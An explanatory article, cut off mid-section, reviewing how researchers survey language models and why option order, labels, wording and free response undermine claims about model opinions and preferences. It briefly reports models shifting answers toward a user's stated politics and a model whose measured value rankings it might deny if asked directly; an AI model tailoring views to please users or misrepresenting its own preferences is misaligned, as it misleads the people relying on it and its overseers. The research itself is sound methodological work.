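# Validity problems in surveying large language models: prompt sensitivity and stated versus revealed preferences

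## How are language models surveyed, and what would make their answers valid?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). In recent years researchers have given these models questionnaires that pollsters and psychologists wrote for people, on subjects such as gun control, religion and what the respondent would like to see happen in the world, and reported the answers as the model's opinions, values or preferences. The method is easy to apply because survey questions look much like the multiple-choice questions used to test a model's knowledge. But opinion questions, unlike knowledge questions, have no right answer to check against, so researchers need separate evidence that the answers measure anything about the model. They disagree about whether the answers do.

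The kind of model being surveyed matters. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes the two phases in which developers train most models. In the first phase, the model learns only to predict text, mostly from the internet, and the result is a base model. A base model may well follow a question with more questions, as many web pages do. In the second phase, developers train the model further to follow instructions or suit human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Nearly every chatbot the public uses is instruction-tuned.

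### Why survey a model?

One reason to survey a language model is to find out whose opinions it reflects. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the American organisation Pew Research. They compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Their measure of agreement accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that assigns all its probability to the next answer down scores 0.67 out of 1, and a model that assigns it all to "not at all" scores 0.

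Each of the 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any of the models did. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's instruction-tuned models tended to resemble liberal, well-off and well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues used the phrase "LM opinions" for brevity, but said they did not think models had opinions of their own, only that they reflected those of the people involved in making them.

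Other researchers want to measure a model's political leaning, reasoning that a slanted model with millions of users could shift public debate. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve articles that used the Political Compass Test for this purpose. The test is an online questionnaire that places respondents on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis.

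The most ambitious surveys try to rank what a model would like to happen. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They used further choices of this kind to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model might deny any such ranking if asked directly. Such numbers are alarming if they describe something real in the model, so it matters how researchers obtain them.

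### Two ways of reading an answer

The usual procedure comes from Santurkar and colleagues. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) called it the de facto standard in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, where they applied it to questions from the American Community Survey. The researcher writes out the question, lists the answers under option labels ("A", "B", "C" and so on) and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of the labels and rescales them to add up to one.

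If a hypothetical model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.15 and "C" 0.05, and spreads the other half over tokens that are not labels, its "opinion distribution" after rescaling is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. Rescaling can therefore discard a large share of the model's probability. Santurkar and colleagues found that their models put 30% or more of the probability on the listed answers on average, which they judged reasonable. Where a question offered a refusal option, they left that option out of the distribution and calculated its probability separately.

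When Pew reports 60%, six in ten respondents picked that answer, whereas 60% from a model means that a single system would produce that answer's letter six times in ten. Santurkar and colleagues had good reasons to compare the two figures, but the model's figure could reflect a spread of human views in the training data or plain uncertainty about which letter comes next. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, by contrast, showed little spread. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on topics where every group of people is divided.

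The other way is to let the model write an answer and read it. Sometimes researchers have to do this because the companies behind closed models reveal few or none of the underlying probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's models, so they had to estimate the probabilities of any answer labels missing from those five. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read the internal scores where developers had published the model. For closed models, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted the choices.

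If the model replies with a bare letter, the two methods should agree, since the counts approach the probabilities as the number of repetitions grows. Their results can differ when the model is likely to write something else. Röttger and colleagues used a program that searched each reply for the listed options. It accepted replies that mentioned exactly one option and marked replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as invalid. A method that looks only at the labels misses such replies. This may partly explain why Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in instruction-tuned models, even though their developers encourage them not to take sides on contentious issues.

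### Measuring preferences in pairs

A model asked to rate 500 outcomes on a scale would give many of them the same score. Pairwise measurement avoids this by repeatedly asking the model which of two outcomes it prefers, then calculating a score for each outcome from the pattern of choices. Each question is a forced choice, meaning the model has to name one of the listed options and can't give a neutral or qualified answer. Mazeika and colleagues told their models to respond with only "A" or "B", and for most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used a program to select the pairs that would be most informative given the answers so far.

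The simplest way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets it out for comparisons of texts. If i has the score sᵢ and j has the score sⱼ, then

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

When the two scores are equal, the probability of choosing i is one half, and it approaches one as i's score rises above the other. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

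Suppose three outcomes X, Y and Z have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The formula then predicts that the model will choose X over Y 73% of the time, and Y over Z also 73% of the time. It also predicts that the model will choose X over Z 88% of the time, even if the model has never been asked to compare them, which makes the method testable. If the model usually picks Z over X instead, its preferences are circular, and no set of scores can fit them. Some researchers report scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where a gap of 600 points corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the higher-scored option. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) typically found a gap of this size between the kinds of question its models liked most and least.

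Mazeika and colleagues fitted the Thurstonian model, which is older than this formula but related to it. It treats the value of each outcome as varying along a bell curve around an average, and it allows some outcomes to vary more than others. As with the formula, the further apart two outcomes' averages are, the more lopsided the choices between them.

These formulas also resemble the way a language model picks its next token. A model computes a raw score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential rule. For just two tokens, "A" and "B", at the ordinary setting for randomness, that rule reduces to exactly the formula above, with the raw scores in place of sᵢ and sⱼ. Buchanan and Foster build on this to argue that economists can observe in a language model the quantity they have to infer in people. The mathematics is right, but it holds for any two tokens,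 including the answers to a spelling quiz. The raw score belongs to the letter "A" in one particular prompt. Treating it as the value of the outcome printed next to that letter assumes that the rest of the prompt makes no difference, and Buchanan and Foster found that this assumption holds only in part. Their twelve models ranked investments in a fairly stable order, but the strength of the preference shifted with how the investments were presented in the menu.

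### Coherence grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues' main finding is that larger models have more coherent preferences. They sampled triples of outcomes and checked for circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X). These were much rarer in larger models, and occurred in less than 1% of triples in the largest. Larger models were also more decisive, and a single set of scores predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

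Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 newer models with different questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the pairwise procedure on seven recent models. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the answers aren't random, whatever produces them.

The coherence of a model's answers doesn't show where they came from. If a model always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet, its choices would never be circular and one set of scores would fit them perfectly, but nobody would say it had a value system. The rankings in *Utility Engineering* are obviously not alphabetical, but their coherence alone doesn't establish what produced them. Zhou and Ackerman similarly say that a ranking of outcomes doesn't establish that the preferred outcome motivates the model.

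### What valid answers would look like

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for about a century, and they divide it into reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. A model that answers "A" to every question will give identical results each time researchers repeat a survey on gun control, but those results will contain no information about any views it has on the subject. Repetition is also a weak check because researchers can switch off the randomness in a model's output, after which the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

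A useful test has to vary the question, starting with features that shouldn't change the answer, such as the order of the options, their labels, or wording that doesn't affect the meaning. A change in the answer caused only by the order of the options is an order effect, and a model that gives the same answer to a reworded question shows paraphrase robustness. Mazeika and colleagues ran checks like these on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation, rephrased the request and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The rankings stayed highly correlated across all these changes.

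The order of the options caused them more trouble. Even leading models sometimes chose "A" (or "B") regardless of which outcome it stood for, so they asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers. They argue that a model sticks to one letter when it is indifferent but has to answer, and they point out that a set of scores fits the averaged data much better. That explanation is plausible for close calls. But averaging would improve the fit just as well if the model simply had a habit of picking one letter, so the better fit isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

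A second test is whether the answer agrees with one obtained in another format. The natural comparison is between a forced choice and an open-ended answer, which the model writes without seeing any options. People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary conversation. *Utility Engineering* includes a small test of this sort, with questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest score a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the scores still failed to predict a good share of the answers.

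The last test is whether the answers predict behaviour. Psychologists call this predictive validity, and Ye and colleagues give the example of test scores that correlate with job performance. For a language model, the equivalent is predicting what the model does in a separate task that doesn't ask for its preferences. A survey may not need to pass this test if the concern is only what a chatbot tells voters, but it does if someone reads exchange rates between human lives as a warning about how the model will act.

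### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices or conduct. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited* because they expected systems trained on human writing to show human inconsistencies.

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences is fairly clear for people, because buying a car costs money and praising one doesn't. It is less clear for language models, because all they do in these experiments is produce text. Mazeika and colleagues describe their forced choices as mainly stated preferences. Buchanan and Foster also have a model pick a letter from a menu of described options, but they call the result a revealed preference. Gu and colleagues count a preference as revealed when the model decides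 a concrete case, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve. This is a scenario choice, meaning that the situation is only described and the model has nothing to carry out afterwards. Wang and colleagues object that such hypothetical cases reveal nothing. They reserve the term for choices between tasks where the model then has to do the task it picked, and *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how models treat different users, follows the same rule. This usage is stricter and closer to that of economics, but the looser ones are common enough that a claim about "revealed preferences" means little unless the reader knows what the model had to do.

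It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Human respondents favour options near the top of a list, and their answers depend on how specific a question is and on what they think sounds respectable. Santurkar and colleagues note that the Pew panel that supplied their data has had trouble with respondents giving respectable-sounding answers. People's choices also regularly differ from the preferences they state. Careful researchers build checks for such problems into their studies of people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), for example, gave its human participants both a values questionnaire and a long set of scenario choices, and repeated five of the scenarios with the options in a different order.

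People who write surveys for humans know roughly which distortions to expect and design around them, but they have no reason to assume that a model has the same ones. It is also not obvious that a word like "values" refers to the same thing in a model as in a person, a problem that Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. A researcher who gives a questionnaire to a language model therefore has to validate it from scratch, even if it has worked well on people for decades.

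## Do the answers depend on the question or on the order and labels of the options?

The easiest check on a questionnaire is to shuffle the options and ask again. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with 43 models, ranging from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about topics such as schooling, income and health insurance. They used the standard method of reading the probabilities a model assigns to the option labels, and compared these with the answers of about 3.2 million people. All of the models are now obsolete, so the results don't describe current chatbots, but later researchers still use the same measures and have the same concern.

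### Shuffling the census

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues began with the options in the census's own order. To measure how evenly a model spread its probability over the k options of a question, they used normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

H is 1 when all the options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. A 90/10 split between two options gives an H of 0.47.

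The entropy of human answers varies a lot from question to question. Americans divide almost evenly into male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. If a model's answers depended on the questions, its entropy should vary too. The base models' entropy rose with model size but stayed much the same from one question to the next.

The explanation turned out to be the letter "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues moved the answers through every possible order while keeping the labels in alphabetical order, and calculated each model's A-bias:

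A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

Here P("A") is the probability of the label "A", averaged over all the orders. A model with no preference for the label scores 0. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which answered "A" to nearly everything. It was about as strong in instruction-tuned as in base models.

Because "A" always came first, this score mixes a preference for the letter with a preference for the top of the list. In another experiment, on several families of older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the letters as well, so that "B" could appear above "A". Most questions showed both preferences, and the letter preference tended to be stronger. They suspected that the models favored "A" because so many English sentences begin with that word. To test this, they replaced "B" with "I", which begins even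 more sentences, and the small models switched to "I". When they used letters of similar frequency, such as "R" and "S", the letter preference weakened somewhat but the position preference grew.

The obvious way to remove the effects of order and labels is to average a model's answers over all the orders of the options, which gives its adjusted response. After this adjustment, base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question, with normalised entropy close to 1. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, so the content evidently had some influence on them. But their answers were generally still more even than the American public's, and less even answers weren't reliably closer to the public's.

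"Closer" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a model's distribution p with a group's distribution q:

KL = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ)

The divergence is 0 bits when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. GPT-4 came closest to the census of all the models, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

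### Why evenly split groups look like the best match

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question by giving "A" a probability of 0.8, whatever "A" stands for. Its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If "yes" is option A, the model appears to be 80% in favour, and its divergence from a group in which 90% say yes is 0.06 bits. If "no" is option A instead, the model appears to be 80% against, and the divergence rises to 1.97 bits.

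Averaging the two orders gives an adjusted response of 50/50. The divergence is now 0 from a group that splits 50/50, 0.03 bits from one that splits 60/40 and 0.74 bits from one that splits 90/10, whether the 90% say *yes* or *no*. Ranking the groups by divergence therefore measures only how evenly each one is split. It gives no information about the model's opinion, because the model's answer never depended on the question. A researcher using this ranking would still report that the model best represents the 50/50 group.

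Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in their real data. For any given model, the more evenly a group's answers were spread across the options, the better the model appeared to represent that group, and the relationship was nearly linear. Much of the apparent difference between models disappeared once they averaged over the option orders.

In the results of Santurkar and colleagues, the base models were close to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and far from people who were over 65 or widowed. In the same polls, people with lower incomes spread their answers most evenly across the options of any income group, and moderates and Protestants or Catholics did so in politics and religion. The over-65s and the widowed had the least even answers for age and marital status. A respondent that answered almost uniformly would therefore produce the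 same ranking without having absorbed anybody's views, so the ranking need not reflect who writes the text on the internet.

For base models, that explanation is hard to improve on. It is weaker for the liberal tilt of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, which may well have been real. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the tilt could be an artefact of the same biases. But they left out OpenAI's models when they reran the opinion polls, because of the cost, so they didn't test the models in which Santurkar and colleagues had seen it. Three large instruction-tuned models from Meta also departed from the straight-line pattern before averaging.

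Other choices unrelated to opinions also affect how closely models appear to match people. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40 million survey answers from models and found that question layout and the method of obtaining answers both significantly changed agreement with human data. Libovický, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that such choices can make models look more or less like people than they are. He proposes also checking whether a model's answers to different questions are related to each other in the same way as people's answers. The model that always favours "A" could match an evenly split public on every question but would do badly on this test.

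### Is the census a fair test?

Most of the prompts asked about "this person", which weakens the reasonable objection that an even spread of probability is sensible because a language model has no sex, health insurance or history of childbirth. Anyone guessing about an unknown American should say that he or she probably hasn't given birth in the past year. The results for the openly published models also held when the prompt named the survey or told the model to answer as if it lived in a US household.

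Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis with opinion questions, using the roughly 1,500 Pew questions from Santurkar and colleagues' study and about 2,300 more from international surveys of attitudes and values. Every model's answers were again closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of any group of people, and groups whose answers were spread more evenly again appeared to match the models better.

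They also checked whether asking the questions one at a time had caused the results. They had each model fill in the whole census form with its earlier answers in view, then trained a program to tell the models' forms from real ones. The program was right more than 90% of the time for every model, with or without the adjustment for option order.

Averaging over the two orders can't distinguish indifference from pure order-following. A model that answers 50/50 in either order has the same adjusted response as one that always gives "A" a probability of 0.8. The A-bias does distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first model and 0.3 for the second. But it doesn't show whether the second model favors "A" out of habit or, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, out of indifference.

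A model can also favor a letter and still lean towards one answer. For example, a model might say yes with probability 0.9 when "yes" is option A and 0.3 when it is option B. Its A-bias is again 0.3, but its adjusted response is 60% yes, so it leans modestly towards yes despite its strong preference for A. Researchers should publish the answers for each order next to the average, because the average alone doesn't show which kind of model they have. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang et al.) estimated the effect of position separately from the preferences and found it to be large in several of its 20 models, so the problem didn't disappear with GPT-4's generation.

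### The most likely letter and the written answer

The results so far depend on the assumption that the most likely letter is the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested this on six instruction-tuned models with 414 of the Pew opinion questions, each with its options in ten different orders. They recorded which option label was most likely to be the first token of the reply, then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option it had chosen.

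The option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the one the model named in its written answer. The mismatch was as high as 66% for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If a chat model begins its answer with "Sure", the relative probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first token have little to do with the option it then names. A model may also refuse to answer, as the small Llama model did for about half of the questions. That was far more than Santurkar and colleagues had found from label probabilities, although they tested different models. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all of it.

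An example in the prompt could also distort the result. When the instructions included a dummy question that ended with "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter model gave the label "C" the highest probability about 85% of the time. The figure was 32% when the instructions instead told the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers to the same prompts were spread more evenly over the options.

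In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than label probabilities when the options were reordered. Refusals probably explain some of this consistency, since a model that always declines a question is perfectly consistent. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found a similar advantage on knowledge questions, where models refuse less. The advantage was largest in the models whose labels and text disagreed most. In the two models with a mismatch above 50%, the text was less biased than even statistically corrected label probabilities. This is a good reason to read what an instruction-tuned model writes, but the order of the options still matters. Reordering them changed the written answers more than any other disturbance in *Look at the Text*, including typos and swapped words.

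### Newer models and the last option

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each model gave written answers to every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The alterations included typos, reversed options, an added or removed middle option, and paraphrases, which had a marked effect of their own.

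All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the last option. When a scale was reversed, models chose the option that had moved from first to last far more often. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than twenty times as often, though such an increase is possible only if the model originally chose it less than 5% of the time. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports the same tendency in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Reversing the response scale shifted its average answer towards the later options by about a fifth of the scale's length.

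This preference for the last option is the opposite of the earlier bias towards "A" at the top of the list, and it isn't clear why. Rupprecht and colleagues used numbers as labels and kept them in place when the answers moved, so a preference for the last position could equally be a preference for the highest number. They also tested only instruction-tuned models, but the difference between these and base models doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias towards "A" in both. Researchers therefore can't correct for order effects by assuming their direction, and have to shuffle the options for each model and each format.

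Larger models were considerably more stable. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often kept exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half of the questions after an alteration, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did so on fewer than 5% on average. Longer scales made nearly all the models less stable.

*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models most directly. The researchers tested for parallel-forms reliability, the requirement that equivalent versions of a questionnaire give the same results. They gave each of 1,235 opinion questions five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options, with four styles of label. They put the questions to eight openly published models from four families, in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

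The base models favoured early options, reacted to the labels, often broke the answer format, and sometimes gave answers on opposite sides of the scale to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half, and the tuned models largely treated equivalent scales as equivalent. Although the remaining variance is still large, this is good evidence that newer instruction-tuned models respond to the content of a question, which was doubtful for much of the 2023 generation.

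When Kandlinger and colleagues randomised the order of the options, their instruction-tuned models were more consistent without option labels than with them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also reports that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' verdicts on moral dilemmas, and concludes that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not hold. In a small pilot in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), even the predictions of models trained on real survey data shifted when the researchers reversed the option labels.

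### Are these the biases that people have?

Tjuatja and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models have the same biases as human respondents. If they did, survey designers could use the corrections they already know, and a biased answer might even count as realistic. The researchers made changes to survey questions that shift people's answers in predictable ways, such as reversing the options or removing "don't know", and changes that people tend to ignore, such as typos. The models generally didn't behave like people. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), they lacked the human biases, including the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, and they reacted to changes in wording that don't affect people's answers.

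Rupprecht and colleagues extended this experiment to newer models and found mixed results, although their title refers to "human-like biases". People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. The models received the list as text but favoured late options, as people do when they hear it. The larger models moved towards the centre of the scale when it had a middle option, as people do. But people also move towards the centre when "don't know" is missing, and none of the nine models consistently reproduced this. Typos that a person would ignore also changed the models' answers.

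## Do the answers survive rewording and free response?

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues changed how they asked the questions in the Political Compass Test, and then removed the answer options. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates between −10 and 10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

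Ten of the twelve earlier papers in the review added an instruction to force a choice. One described this as giving the model the freedom to show its biases, but the instruction rules out most of what the model might have written. Only three of the twelve tested the robustness of their results in any way beyond repeating the same prompt.

### Removing the pressure to choose

Röttger and colleagues first gave ten instruction-tuned models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Three of the four OpenAI models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only about three quarters of the propositions.

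The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. Another count showed that 63 gave arguments for both sides of the proposition and 22 gave arguments for one side. Most of the replies addressed the proposition but didn't match any of the answer options.

The researchers then tried four increasingly severe instructions to force an answer. They ranged from telling the model to answer only with the label to adding that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that included threats. A survey that compares models under one such instruction therefore also compares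 how readily they obey it, and may leave out the models that don't.

### Ten ways of asking for an opinion

Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrase robustness on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had given the most valid answers. They opened the prompt in ten ways that mean nearly the same thing, asking for the model's "opinion", "view", "perspective" and so on, and kept everything else constant.

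GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) between two other wordings, becoming more left-wing and less libertarian. Both changes are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election.

GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings of the prompt, it gave at least one answer that contradicted the others on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed on the same side of most propositions under all ten wordings. The instability is concentrated in particular questions, which a researcher could identify and then drop or report separately.

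### Writing instead of choosing

In the last experiment, the researchers asked for open-ended answers, such as a personal blog post or a statement on a podcast. They still told the model to take a clear stance, so the responses weren't entirely free. GPT-4 then sorted the texts into agreement, disagreement or neither, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly on a sample of 200.

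GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 propositions between multiple choice and free response, and Mistral did so on 23. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues also report that about two thirds of the changes on economic questions went from left to right, and that most of those on social questions went from authoritarian to libertarian.

That shift could be a by-product of how the test is scored. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. They found that 18 propositions count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social one. Agreeing is the left-wing answer to half of the economic propositions and the right-wing answer to the other half. On the social axis, agreeing appears to be the authoritarian answer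 to 31 propositions and the libertarian answer to the other 12.

If so, a model that switched from agreement to disagreement on randomly chosen social propositions would move in the libertarian direction 72% of the time, without any change in ideology. The reported figures are 69.2% for Mistral (9 of 13 changes) and 84.6% for GPT-3.5 (11 of 13). Chance would produce 11 or more about a quarter of the time. On the economic axis, chance would give 50%, and the reported figures are 66.6% (only 4 of 6 changes) and 70.0% (7 of 10). A tendency to disagree when writing, or to agree when ticking boxes, could therefore account for the whole shift.

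This is an inference from two papers, neither of which includes the calculation. It also depends on whether agreeing with the 31 propositions raises or lowers the social score. Debevc and colleagues state that strongly disagreeing with every proposition scores +4.36 on the social axis, which is authoritarian and would imply the opposite of this inference. But when they told models to accept each proposition's premise, social scores rose in all 12 model variants they tested. That is consistent with agreement being the authoritarian answer, so the plus sign is probably a mistake.

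### Direction and position

The test may still show which way a model leans, even if it measures the model's exact position poorly. The scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved a lot, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) defends its use of the test on these grounds, citing earlier work by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different political questionnaires.

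Agreement between questionnaires that share a format is weak evidence, because a habit such as disagreeing with whatever is proposed could affect the answers to all of them. Debevc and colleagues have better evidence from eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, which they tested with 300 combinations of language, wording, layout and option order. The larger models leaned libertarian-left on average. The researchers also measured the share of individual answers that pointed that way. A model that always agrees or always disagrees would score 50% on this measure. The largest Gemma model scored about 70% on both axes, so a fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing doesn't explain its lean.

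The smallest Gemma model scored 50% and landed near the centre of the compass. Averaging over the option orders pushes a model's score towards (0, 0) if it answers at random or always picks the same option label or position. A central score can therefore mean either that the model has balanced views or that its answers don't depend on the questions.

Bernardelle and colleagues' robustness checks also only partly support the defence. They had seven models take the test as many different personas. The larger models were generally more stable than the smaller ones when the researchers reordered the answer options, but not when they reworded the prompt. On their stability score, which combines several measures, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.93 under reordering and 0.68 under rewording. The average position of its personas moved by about half a point on each axis.

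The results support a claim such as "the larger models in these families usually come out libertarian-left on this test", which is more than sceptics of the test might expect. They don't support ranking two models that both sit in that quadrant, or concluding that an update has moved a chatbot a point to the left, because a change of wording can produce differences of the same size. "Left" here also means left of a centre that the test's makers chose. Debevc and colleagues note that, as far as they know, the test has not been substantially revised since it went online in 2001.

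### Asking about ordinary use

Based on their results, Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models in the way people are likely to use them, accompany every result with extensive robustness tests, and make local rather than global claims. For example, a researcher would say "GPT-3.5 argues against this proposition when asked for a blog post" rather than "GPT-3.5 is a left-libertarian."

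In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) put the first recommendation into practice. They took 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations and combined them with 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made about 2.49 million prompts. They ran a sample of these on eight models and had one of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, classify the stance of every reply.

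With neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Its usual stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of those, and for or against on the other 111. The models' stances were also very similar to each other. The researchers could compare the replies with votes by self-described Democrats and Republicans on an American website for 20 issues, and the models were closer to the Democrats on 17.

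This is the best evidence that a model's political direction can be stable, because the direction holds across a thousand realistic requests per issue and doesn't depend on a four-point scale. But the threshold was only half of the replies, and 20 issues with volunteer voters are weak grounds for a partisan label. Users could also usually override the model's default stance, which a survey that reports a single opinion per issue would not show. GPT-4o mini mostly complied on 167 issues when the prompt asked for a positive text, and on 197 when it asked for a negative one.

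The user's vocabulary still affects newer models' answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the vocabulary reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for seven openly published models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

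The loaded terms carry meanings of their own, and people react to them too, so these reversals aren't quite failures of paraphrase robustness. But they show that an account of "the model's position" is incomplete without a description of who is asking. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards the user's side. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

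Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that, across the seven openly published models, multiple-choice and open-ended answers fell on the same side of an issue 70.6% of the time. Röttger and colleagues had found reversals on roughly a third of propositions with much older models and a different method, so the mismatch between formats has persisted.

Another remedy is to give the model more context. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) included answers from human survey respondents in the prompt as examples, which made the measurements more stable. However, the result then describes how the model responds when given those examples, rather than how it would respond to a user who asked the question without them.

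### What happens to the neutral answers

If models often decline to take sides, a survey can give them that option, but *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that doing so has large effects of its own. The researchers asked 24 models which of two abstract values they put first, using pairs from a list of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. They then gave the same models 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflicted. They call the second set of answers revealed preferences, although the models were choosing what to do in described scenarios. They ranked the 16 values from each set of answers and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

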